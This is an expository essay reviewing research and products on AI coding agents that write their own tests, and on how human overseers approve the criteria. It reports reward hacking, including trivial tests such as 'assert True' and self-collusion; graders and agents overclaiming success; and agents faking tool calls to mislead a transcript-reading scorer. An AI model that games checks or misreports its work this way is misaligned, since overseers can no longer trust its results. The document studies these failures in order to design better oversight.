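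### When people have already stated the theorem

An agent that proves a theorem usually works to a standard somebody else chose. If a mathematician asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the agent can't satisfy her by proving that there are at least three. PutnamBench, which Amster and colleagues used for many of their examples, contains competition problems with the theorem already written in a formal language. Once the theorem is fixed, a computer can check the proof, and the overseer doesn't need to know how the agent found it.

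Aggarwal and colleagues made a similar separation for software. Their system wrote its own specifications while collecting examples, but they evaluated it on specifications that people had written.

People can still make mistakes when they translate a theorem into a formal language. For example, they might replace "for every number there is a larger prime", which means that the primes never run out, with "for some number there is a larger prime", which is true because 3 is larger than 2. Amster and colleagues planted errors of this kind. But a theorem is often short, and many mathematicians may have agreed on what it means long before an agent tries to prove it.

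Software requests are rarely this settled. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro change or add nine functions on average, and each may need its own specification. Some requirements can't be written as preconditions and postconditions. Ma and colleagues could not build specifications for 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro with any of their verification systems, mostly because the developers had only renamed or moved code. Maintainers in METR's study also turned down patches that worked but were badly written, and a proof of a program's behavior doesn't cover how well the code is written.

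## Training models to write the tests as well as the code

Training can make a model better at writing tests as well as code. This is useful partly because people don't write enough good tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-A1* that even carefully prepared coding problems usually come with only three to five tests, so a wrong solution can pass by luck or by handling only common inputs. The tests also stay the same while the model improves. Once all of its attempts at a problem pass, the model learns nothing more from that problem, even if some attempts still contain bugs. A model that writes tests could look for those bugs.

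### Why one model drifts toward easy tests

In the simplest version, called self-play, one model writes both the solutions and the tests. Solutions are rewarded for passing tests, but it's harder to decide when to reward a test. If tests are rewarded whenever correct solutions pass, the model can write tests that every program passes. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `assert True`, a line of Python that checks nothing. If tests are rewarded when solutions fail, the model can write a test with a wrong expected answer, which every correct solution will fail.

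*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes training a model first to write tests that a correct solution passes, and then to write tests that also catch wrong solutions. If the model had to do both from the start, it would succeed too rarely to learn much.

Self-play has a further problem if the model can read a solution while writing tests for it. The model can then write easy tests that the solution will pass, and the reward for the solution makes up for the lower reward for the tests. Wang and colleagues call this self-collusion. The usual defense is to show the model only the problem while it writes tests, but its tests then tend to miss bugs specific to one solution.

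Something similar can happen when a model sets its own repair tasks. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model plants bugs in real software, writes tests that define the repair, and then attempts the repair. When given only basic instructions for planting bugs, the model made superficial one-line changes.

### Solutions against tests in CURE

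*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a method that trains one model to write both code and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests. Each test consists of an input and an expected output. The training program runs every solution on every test and records the results in a table, with a row for each solution and a column for each test.

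After training, an agent can use the same kind of table to decide which solution to hand in, by picking the one that passes the most tests. This works only if correct solutions tend to pass more of the tests than wrong solutions do. Wang and colleagues express this condition with the quantity

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

where

- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct, meaning that its expected output is right
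- p_01 is the probability that a wrong solution passes a correct test
- p_00 is the probability that a wrong solution passes a wrong test.

A correct solution passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The first part of the formula is therefore how often a correct solution passes a test that a wrong solution fails, and the second part is how often the reverse happens. For a random generated test, μ equals J, the gap between how often good and bad work passes.

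Here are two invented cases, each with 100 tests:

| | μ is positive | μ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong tests | 20 | 70 |
| Chance that a wrong solution passes a correct test (p_01) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a wrong solution passes a wrong test (p_00) | 10% | 60% |
| Tests that a correct solution passes | 80 | 30 |
| Tests that a wrong solution passes, on average | 40 + 2 = 42 | 15 + 42 = 57 |
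| μ | 0.38 | −0.27 |

In the first case, the correct solution comes out ahead 40% of the time with one test, because both solutions often get the same result, and more than 99% of the time with 16. In the second case, adding tests makes the agent more likely to pick the wrong solution. The correct one comes out ahead 15% of the time with one test, about 5% with 16 and almost never with 100. Wang and colleagues prove that as the number of tests grows, the chance that the correct solution comes out ahead approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if it is negative.

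The second case could easily happen in the shop if the model assumed one customer per email address, because many of its solutions would then contain the same mistake as its tests. A model could have a positive μ on most problems and a negative μ on those it misreads, so a good average doesn't protect the overseer from mistakes that the code and tests share.

### How CURE punishes permissive tests

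The training program estimates each test's contribution to μ from the table. To do this, it needs to know which solutions are correct, so it uses tests that came with the problem. A solution counts as correct if it passes all of those given tests. A generated test's reward is then:

- the number of wrong solutions it rejects, if all of the correct solutions pass it
- minus the number of wrong solutions that pass it, if any correct solution fails it.

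Suppose six of the 16 solutions are correct and ten are wrong. The table compares this reward with a simpler one, which gives a test a score of 1 if all the correct solutions pass it and 0 otherwise.

| Generated test | CURE's reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all six correct solutions and rejects eight wrong ones | +8 | 1 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects one correct solution and passes seven wrong ones | −7 | 0 |

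The simple reward gives the useful test and the empty one the same score. CURE gives the empty test a score of 0, so training discourages it whenever the model's other tests for the problem score higher on average.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with each reward. With the simple reward, wrong solutions passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong tests. With CURE's reward, the figures fell to 36.5% and 9.1%, a clear improvement, but wrong solutions still passed more than a third of the correct tests.

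CURE improved models' tests much more than their code. For models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the share of generated tests that were correct rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points, while the share of solutions that were correct rose by 5.3 points. When the model wrote 16 solutions and used 16 of its own tests to pick one, the improvement was 9.0 points.

### Two models with opposed rewards

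Code-A1 trains two copies of the same model separately, one to write code and the other to write tests. The code model gets more reward when its solutions pass the tests, and the test model gets more when they fail.

For each problem, the training program also stores the generated tests that past solutions failed, in what Wang and colleagues call the Mistake Book. Each stored test has a count of failures, which falls each time a later solution passes the test. The test leaves the store when the count reaches zero. This stops the code model from bringing back an old bug when it fixes another. The stored tests also give the test model a baseline, since its new tests should be harder.

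Let H be the share of stored tests that a solution passes, N the share of new tests that it passes, and V the share of the new tests that are valid. The two rewards are

code reward = ½(H + N)

test reward = αV + (1 − α) × ½(H − N + 1)

For the code reward, N is an average over several sets of new tests. If a problem has no stored tests yet, the code reward is N, and the second half of the test reward uses 1 − N. The weight α sets how much validity matters compared with difficulty, and Wang and colleagues set it to 0.5.

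Suppose a solution passes 80% of the stored tests. The test model can write hard tests, of which the solution passes 40%, or easy tests, which the solution always passes. All of the tests are valid.

| New tests | Code reward | Test reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.60 |

The test model earns more by writing hard tests, but a single model that earned the rewards for both tests and code would get more in total by writing easy ones, which is how collusion could arise. The incentive to write easy tests may be weaker in practice, because training algorithms often compare tests only with other tests. In their self-play experiments, Wang and colleagues hid the solutions from the model while it wrote tests, so their results don't show how common collusion would be without that precaution.

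The test model in Code-A1 can safely read the code because it gains nothing when the code passes. Reading the code helps it find bugs in a particular solution. In one problem, the code had to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The code model's solution passed all the tests supplied with the problem but sometimes listed the same set twice. After training, the test model wrote a test with the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of 0. The only correct set is −2, 1, 1, which the faulty solution would repeat.

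### Small differences in the results

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with self-play and with training on the fixed tests supplied with the problems. The scores are averages over three coding benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model size | Before training | Human tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
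| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 has the highest score at every size, but it beats the human tests by only 0.35 to 1.01 points. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be chance. The human tests may also be a weaker comparison than they sound. Wang and colleagues describe them as human-annotated, but they come from KodCode, a collection described as synthetic in its title.

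When the test model couldn't read the code, the smallest model's score fell from 56.95 to 55.00, which is lower than self-play's 55.88. Splitting the work between two models therefore seems to help only because the test model can then read the code without an incentive to write easy tests. Removing the store of past failures lowered the score from 56.95 to 55.78.

The weight on validity (α) also mattered. The test model wrote trivial tests when it was rewarded only for validity (α = 1). Rewarding only difficulty (α = 0) made training unstable, and the model became much worse at writing tests that were both valid and able to catch bugs.

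There is less evidence that tests need to get harder during training. Wang and colleagues had the finished test model write one set of tests, then trained a new code model on that fixed set. The new model scored 56.75, almost as high as the 56.95 from full Code-A1 training. Most of the benefit may come from having better tests, whether or not they change as the code model improves.

### What the overseer still supplies

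Neither CURE nor Code-A1 lets the models decide what counts as correct. In CURE, the reward for a solution depends only on the given tests, so the model can't increase that reward by writing weak tests. This removes the main incentive to collude.

Code-A1 runs every generated test on a reference solution. If the test model predicted the wrong answer, the training program replaces it with the reference solution's answer and lowers the test's validity score. The program also discards tests that crash or repeat earlier ones. The test model therefore proposes the tests, but their expected answers come from the reference solution. Wang and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, since many tasks have no reference solution.

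In newer work on real software, *ExecCritic* (2026) similarly rewards a model for a test only if the test fails on the faulty program and passes on the fixed one. For tests that meet this requirement, the reward depends on how well they separate correct patches from incorrect ones. The Qwen Team applies the same fail-and-pass check to its graders.

CURE needs no reference code, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that it still uses given tests to label the solutions and calculate the rewards. Wang, Yang and colleagues also used a finished CURE model to write all of the tests for training a different model, which improved about as much as it did with given tests. But the CURE model had learned to write tests with the help of given ones, so the overseer's tests still shaped the reward indirectly.

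Checking tests against a reference solution can also mislead. *LLM-Based Test Generation* notes that this check assumes that the solution meets the requirement and that the tests ignore its incidental behavior. Suppose the shop owner doesn't care about the order of the rows, but the reference solution sorts them by date. A test that compares the whole output would reject a solution that sorts them by name. A model that earns its reward by making solutions fail could learn to look for such differences, which would produce more false rejects.

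Some wrong answers in the tests may do little harm. In *X-Coder* (2026), a project that trains on artificial problems and tests, 5.27% of the tests had the wrong expected answer. The reward was the share of tests passed, so one wrong test changed it only slightly. All attempts at a problem were also run on the same tests, which canceled part of the error. But using the same tests doesn't help when a wrong test favors one kind of solution, as it would if the tests and the solution shared a misreading of the problem.

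### Choosing by agreement, without training

Researchers have tried to remove the anchor in several ways. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, do it without any training. Their method improves the solutions and tests for one problem at a time:

1. The model suggests ways to solve the problem and ways in which each could fail. It uses these ideas to write 16 solutions and 16 tests.
2. For each test input, the model works out the answer four times. The test stays only if at least three answers agree.
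3. A program runs every solution on every test. Over up to five rounds, the model replaces solutions that fail everything, rewrites tests that very few solutions pass, and repairs solutions that fail a widely passed test. It also replaces tests that all or none of the solutions pass.
4. If several solutions tie for the most tests passed, the program runs them on new inputs and favors the largest group that gives the same outputs.

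This method raised the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved from 22.1% to 33.2%, when the model wrote 16 solutions and picked one. The CURE model of the same size, trained on 4,500 problems with given tests, solved 32.9%. The method also raised the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3%, compared with 54.9% for CURE.

CoSPlay's tests were much more accurate than CURE's but hardly better for choosing solutions. A test can have the right answer and still be so easy that incorrect code passes it. When each set of tests was used to pick from the same untrained model's solutions, the chosen solution was correct for 31.9% of problems with CoSPlay's tests and 31.0% with CURE's.

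Hu and colleagues also calculate when a model is too weak for this to work. Their condition is equivalent to requiring a positive μ. In CURE's notation, the share of correct tests has to be more than

p_00 / (1 − p_01 + p_00)

In the two invented cases, this is about 17% and 55%. The second set of tests falls short because only 30% are correct. Asking the model for the same answer four times can raise the share of correct tests, but it won't remove a mistake the model makes consistently. The gains were also smaller for a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 65.7% to 68.2%.

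### Training on agreement

Training without an anchor is riskier, because it can make the model more likely to repeat whatever mistakes it agreed on. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model answered school mathematics problems and was rewarded when a judge without an answer key accepted its answers. The judge's approval rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Adding judges from other model families wouldn't have solved the problem. After training, judges from three families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted.

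In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task in which a model writes short programs and then predicts what they will print. A check runs each program twice and keeps it for training only if it works and prints the same thing both times. With this check, the model's accuracy rose from about 14% to 67–71%. It rose even when the reward depended only on how often the model's own predictions agreed.

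Without the check, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward. When predictions were rewarded for agreeing with each other, they soon all did, and nearly all were wrong. Rewarding predictions for matching the real output didn't help either, because the training set filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run. Letting in 5% of the programs that failed the check raised the gap between agreement and accuracy from 16 to 44 percentage points, although accuracy on new problems held up until a much larger share was let in.

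The check in this task needs no human labels because running a program shows what it prints, but running the shop's script won't reveal whether the owner wanted to merge the couple. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training needs some outside check, but it makes such a check look easier to find than it usually is.

### Replacing thousands of labels with ten

ZeroCoder comes closest to training a model to write code and tests with no given answers. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions and eight sets of tests. A selection rule then picks the solutions that seem correct, based on the results of running the solutions against the tests. Training rewards the selected solutions and any test that a selected solution passes. A test gets a bonus for catching mutants, which are copies of that solution with small deliberate errors. The bonus is meant to discourage tests like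 `assert True`, which pass whatever the code does.

Fan and colleagues tried four versions of the selection rule on three models. On average, coding scores rose by 8.6% relative to the untrained models. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 34.7 to between 35.1 and 39.8, depending on the rule. Without given tests, an overseer wouldn't know which rule to choose. Training the model to write better tests also seems to have been necessary. When the same model trained only on coding, using tests written by its untrained version, its score fell to 31.1. When it wrote new tests during training but wasn't trained to write them better, it scored 32.9.

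The selection rules also became less reliable in some runs, a problem that Fan and colleagues call selector drift. Each rule makes fixed assumptions about how often solutions and tests are right, and these no longer hold as the model changes. The rule can then reward more wrong solutions. The model's own results don't show this, so the researchers could detect it only by running the selected solutions on the official tests.

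The remedy uses ten problems with known solutions and tests. Before each training step, the program tries 80 settings of the selection rule on those ten problems and keeps the one that most often picks a correct solution. This takes about 2% of the training time. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 42.2, compared with 43.2 when it had known solutions and tests for every problem. Without the bonus for catching mutants, it scored 35.3, so the ten problems weren't enough to make up for weak tests.

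The direct rewards that the ten problems also supply don't explain the improvement. When Fan and colleagues gave the other selection rules the same ten problems for rewards only, the model scored between 35.0 and 37.4. One of those rules had scored 39.8 without labels and 37.1 with them, which suggests that differences of two or three points can be chance. So the gap between 42.2 and 43.2 is too small to show that full labels are better.

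These are contest and textbook problems, so ten examples may represent the rest fairly well. The shop owner would have to choose her examples more carefully. If none of the databases she had cleaned by hand contained a couple who shared an email address, the selection rule could keep favoring solutions that merge their records.

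## Agent proposes, overseer approves

An overseer can use what an agent knows about a job without letting it set its own standard. Propose-and-approve does this in four steps:

1. The agent drafts criteria and explains how to check each one.
2. The overseer accepts, edits or refuses them.
3. Both sides keep a record of the agreed version.
4. Someone other than the agent grades the finished work against that record.

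Suppose the shop owner's agent reads her database and proposes that no two rows may share both a name and an email address. This is better than her own email test because it doesn't treat most couples who share an email address as duplicates. But she knows a father and son who share both a name and an email address, so she adds that people with different birthdays are different customers. Public buyers do something similar when they approve standards that suppliers propose.

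Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, argue that such an agreement should be kept in a structured document with numbered versions that people can inspect, rather than in a prompt. In their example, an agent rebooks a work trip after a meeting moves. The document lists acceptance criteria, such as arriving before the meeting starts, and requires the agent to ask if the meeting time is missing. The overseer can see from a blank field what is still undecided. Armesto and Kolb have not tested this proposal.

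### TiCoder: approving one test at a time

People find it hard to write enough tests to make their meaning clear, but they can often judge a test that somebody shows them. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues built the tool TiCoder around this idea in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). In one of their problems, the task is to write a function that recognizes lowercase letters joined by an underscore. A model writes many candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder asks the user whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". A user who meant exactly two groups of letters answers no, and TiCoder drops every program that accepts that string.

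Each test pairs an input i with an expected output o. If c(i) is what program c returns for that input, the three possible answers work like this:

- "Yes" removes every program for which c(i) ≠ o.
- "No" removes every program for which c(i) = o.
- "Undefined" removes nothing. It is for tests with no right answer, such as one that asks for the square root of −4.

Lahiri and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex model of the time and a simulated user. Asking the user one question raised the share of problems solved by 22.5 percentage points on MBPP and 24.8 on HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems. Asking five questions raised it by 37.7 and 54.0 points.

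Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried a later version on seven models. It chooses the test that divides the remaining programs most evenly. If P programs pass a test and F fail it, the test's score is

min(P, F) / max(P, F)

Suppose the shop owner's agent has written 12 scripts. Six keep a couple as two customers and six merge them. A test about the couple scores 6/6 = 1, and either answer removes six scripts. If 11 scripts keep a merged customer's old orders and one loses them, a test about orders scores only 1/11, so the owner gets the question about the couple first. But if all 12 scripts merge the couple, the owner most needs to see the test about the couple, yet it scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the list.

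The table gives the share of MBPP problems for which TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct.

| Model | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 3 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 14.9% | 28.6% | 37.9% | 45.2% | 53.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.2% | 68.0% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.9% | 75.1% | 77.3% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4-32k | 67.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.0% | 83.7% |

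One question added about 15 points on average across all seven models and both collections, and five added about 26. Five questions added about 33 if the user also supplied the right output whenever a test was wrong. Fakhoury and colleagues give an average of about 46 points, but their results for the individual models don't support a figure that high. The stronger models gained little after the first question, partly because TiCoder can only choose among programs the model has already written. At least one of GPT-4-32k's 100 programs was correct on 87% of the problems.

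These gains are an upper limit, because the simulated user took every answer from a reference solution and so never made a mistake. Some of the improvement may also come from how TiCoder ranks the remaining programs, by the number of the model's tests they pass, which it could do without a user.

### What happened when people answered

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a study with 15 programmers, who each did three tasks with a different assistant for each. In every task, the model had written four wrong programs, and the researchers added a correct one. The first assistant showed all five. The second first asked whether two proposed tests should pass, and the third showed two inputs and asked for the right outputs. These two assistants then removed the programs that disagreed with the answers. The programmer had to pick the correct program or decide that there wasn't one.

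| | No questions | Judge two tests | Supply two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise to 84% was statistically significant, as were both drops in mental load. The rise to 64% and the differences in time were not significant. The researchers had chosen tests that were sure to remove one or two wrong programs if the programmer answered correctly, which a real tool can't guarantee.

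Judging a proposed test also makes it easier to accept a wrong answer. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone shown the correct answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the model had proposed 3, people might not have caught the error.

A mistake like this is serious in TiCoder because it removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question. An overseer could also work out a few answers before looking at the agent's. If the answers differed, one of them would be wrong.

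### Approving decisions instead of tests

TiCoder works on single functions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to features in a larger program. The tool, Aporia, asks the user yes-or-no questions about the design. For software that manages a conference, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The user can answer yes and add that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either. Aporia stores the decision in an editable list, and one agent turns the decision into tests before another writes the code.

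Kasibatla and colleagues had 14 programmers build one feature with Aporia and another with Claude Code, which proposed a written plan for approval. Both tools used the same model. Afterwards, the programmers described from memory the rules their software followed, such as who could see which details of a paper. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described conflicted with the code, versus 12.1% with Claude Code. After accounting for the task and the order, such conflicts were 79% less likely with Aporia.

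The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, without reporting significantly more effort. With Claude Code, the easiest option was to accept the whole plan. While filling in the survey, one programmer realized, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

The study measured whether people knew what their software did, not whether the software was good. The programmers liked the list of decisions much more than the tests, which only four of the 14 agreed were useful. If users approve a decision and ignore its test, the test can be weak even when the decision is right, so an overseer should check what a few of the tests would reject.

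### An AI approver

The approver can also be an AI agent, as in the application-building system that an engineer at Anthropic described in 2026. Before each round, the agent that wrote the code and the agent that checked it agreed on what "done" meant. The agreements were detailed. When the system was building a video game maker, the third round's agreement listed 27 criteria for the level editor.

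The engineer separated the two jobs because agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. But the evaluator was also lenient. In early runs, it found real faults, dismissed them as minor, and approved the work. The engineer searched its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. This took several rounds, and the evaluator still missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

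He compared the system with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a game maker. The system cost more than 20 times as much, but its game was playable, while the single agent's game didn't respond to any controls. This was one developer's comparison on a few applications. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the agreements, because the system had a planner, an agent that expanded the request into 16 features over ten rounds.

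When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the rounds and the agreements that went with them. He kept the planner and had the evaluator check the application after the generator finished building it. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator still found that users couldn't drag sound clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. He concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't do the job reliably by itself.

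### How lenient the graders are

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured this leniency on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. An agent wrote a patch for each task, and a fresh copy of the same model reviewed the patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another condition, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs first.

| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | Drop in estimate when told to find bugs: good patches | Drop in estimate when told to find bugs: bad patches |
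|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 8 points | 16 points |

Looking for bugs made all three models less overconfident. The share of bad patches that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so it got no better at telling them apart. The other two seemed to improve at this, though the sample was too small to be sure.

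Later models have the same problem. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their final scores on a programming benchmark by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol rated itself in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests a reason. An agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. Faulty code produced an error message, but a poor business decision usually didn't. The shop owner's agent would get the same uneven feedback. If it misspelled a column name, the database would return an error, but it could merge a couple's records without warning.

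### Finish conditions in current products

Several products now let a user set a finish condition and leave an agent to work until it is met. In Claude Code, the condition might be that all the tests in one folder pass. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that each time the agent finishes a turn, a small, fast model normally reads the condition and the conversation, then classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. Anthropic advises users to state how the agent should prove the result and what it must not change, such as other test files.

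This model can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what appears in the conversation, and an agent could mislead it by faking evidence there. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) mentions an incident in which agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls (steps in which an agent runs a command or uses another program). Claude Code users can avoid relying on the transcript by setting up a script that runs the check itself.

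Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, has a feature called outcomes. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the user supplies a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a separate grader compares the finished product with it. The grader works in its own context, so the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it, and its comments go back to the agent for another attempt. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points in the company's own tests.

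OpenAI's Codex has a similar goal feature, but the documentation describes no separate grader. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex itself uses the text of the goal to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* adds that Codex stops when it is confident it has met the condition. Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) described the feature the same way when it came out in April. The user sets the standard, but the agent grades its own work, and the studies of overconfidence suggest that it will often stop too early. The documentation for OpenHands, another coding agent, recommends grading with a second model that is independent of the agent's own.

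In all of these products, the user can write the condition alone. The process becomes propose-and-approve when the agent writes the draft. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to interview the user and draft a goal with clear success criteria. Anthropic suggests showing Claude a good example and asking it to write a rubric based on what makes the example good. The shop owner could use the small database she cleaned by hand as the example.

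Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes regular use of this arrangement at the security company, where engineers had Codex draft the goals for its own bug searches in open-source software. One engineer asked in a sentence or two for a goal to find a single critical flaw in a program called kubernetes-client. Codex's draft listed what would not count, such as an attack by someone who already had administrator access. The engineers found these drafts quicker to produce and usually tighter than goals they would have written themselves.

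### Criteria that nobody proposed

An approver can easily judge the criteria on a list but may not notice that one is missing. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers labeled it strong, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

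An automatic check found the gap. The check starts with a correct result, changes it in various ways, and counts how many of the changed results the specification rejects. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. Suppose the check tries four wrong ones:

| Wrong result | Does the specification reject it? |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3 | Yes, because 3 appears twice |
| 2, 5 | Yes, because 5 is not in both lists |
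| 2 | No |
| Empty list | No |

The specification rejects only half of them, and the two it accepts show what is missing: the result has to include every shared element.

The shop owner can do this without reading any code. Before approving a test, she can ask the agent for examples of bad databases that the test should reject, and have somebody run the test on them. She should add some of her own, such as one that merges a couple into a single customer, because the agent's examples may miss the same mistakes that its test misses. Lahiri notes that the wrong results need to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make.

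Trail of Bits asks Codex to draft a goal, list the ways a lazy model could meet it, and rewrite the goal to rule them out. The engineers add other shortcuts to the list as they find them. For example, they noticed that Codex tended not to read a whole codebase even when asked to, so they built a tool that records which lines it has read. This advice comes from experience, not a controlled experiment, but it takes little effort to try.

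### Lists that are too long

If each of the game maker's ten rounds had needed 27 criteria, a human approver would have had to read 270. Many people would stop reading carefully long before the end. In early trials of Aporia, too many questions at once overwhelmed the programmers and too few left them waiting, so Kasibatla and colleagues settled on five at a time. They also replaced open questions with yes-or-no ones and put a short summary above each test.

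TiCoder asks fewer questions by choosing the tests on which the candidate programs disagree most. This saves the approver time, but some wrong tests may go unseen. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) calls for comparing targeted questions with approval of every test, to measure how many errors remain for a given number of interruptions.

An overseer can also approve a general rule once and review only the exceptions. In Armesto and Kolb's travel example, the agent may make a change without asking if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. The shop owner could let the agent merge two rows whenever the name, birthday and phone number all match. The owner would then review only the pairs where one differs.

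A long list can also make the agent's work worse. When Trail of Bits put "find bugs" and "achieve high coverage" in the same goal, Codex did much better on one than on the other. The engineers got better results by giving each agent a single outcome. An overseer who wants several things may therefore get better work by splitting the job than by adding to the list.

### Approvers with the same blind spots

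Two agents may agree on a test because both have misunderstood the job. Kaddour and colleagues asked models from three companies to predict, before any work began, whether an agent would succeed. All three made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

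Using a different model as the approver removes one source of bias. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches than for other models' patches. But Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches above its own, and all the reviewers were overconfident about every model's patches. An overseer who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for a different kind of evidence as well as a different model.

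When Trail of Bits searched for bugs in the Rust programming language, one AI judge checked whether each suspected bug was a real security risk. A different model then judged the proof of concept, a demonstration that the bug can be exploited. The team reported a bug only if it passed both judges and a final human check. The demonstration helps because it depends on what the program does when it runs, not only on whether a model finds the argument convincing.

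But no demonstration can show what the user wanted. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. In Anthropic's experiment, the generator and the evaluator started from a planner's expansion of a single sentence, so they could agree on all 27 criteria for the level editor and still miss something the engineer cared about. When he tried the finished game maker, he had to work out for himself that he needed to create the characters and objects before he could place them in a level.

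## What contracts do when the supplier proposes the standard

A company that pays for custom software usually decides for itself whether to accept it, even if the supplier has already tested it thoroughly. In Extreme Programming, the programmers test their own code, but a feature isn't finished until it passes all of the customer's tests.

Suppose a supplier builds a new checkout for a shop's website, and it passes all 400 of the supplier's tests. None of the tests uses a gift voucher, because nobody at the supplier knew the shop sold them. When the shop's owner tries a voucher, the checkout rejects it. The tests helped the supplier find its own mistakes, but the owner never agreed to accept the work if it passed them. If she had signed a list of tests that the supplier drafted, her position would be weaker, because the missing voucher test would be partly her oversight.

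US government contracts also separate the supplier's testing from the buyer's decision. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs purchases by federal agencies. Under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, an interim rewrite of those rules, an authorized government representative must be the one to accept the work, and no contract may prevent the government from inspecting it. Within those limits, a supplier can do most of the testing and even propose the standard.

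### Bidders who draft the standard

An agency buying a service can write detailed requirements itself, or it can publish a statement of objectives, which describes the results it wants, and ask bidders to work out the rest. DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Change to Performance-based Acquisition* (2006) added a definition of this document to the FAR. Each bidder responds with a performance work statement, which describes the outcomes it will deliver, and can propose measurable standards for them. *37.603 Performance standards* then requires the agency to decide whether those standards meet its needs.

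*37.604 Quality assurance surveillance plans* also lets an agency require each bidder to propose a plan for how the government will monitor the work. The agency treats the proposal as a suggestion when it develops its own plan.

Suppose an agency wants its staff's computer problems fixed quickly. One bidder offers to answer 95% of calls within 30 seconds, and another offers to fix 85% of problems within four hours. The first bidder could meet its standard without fixing anything. A third bidder offers software that repairs most faults before anyone notices them, so few people need to call.

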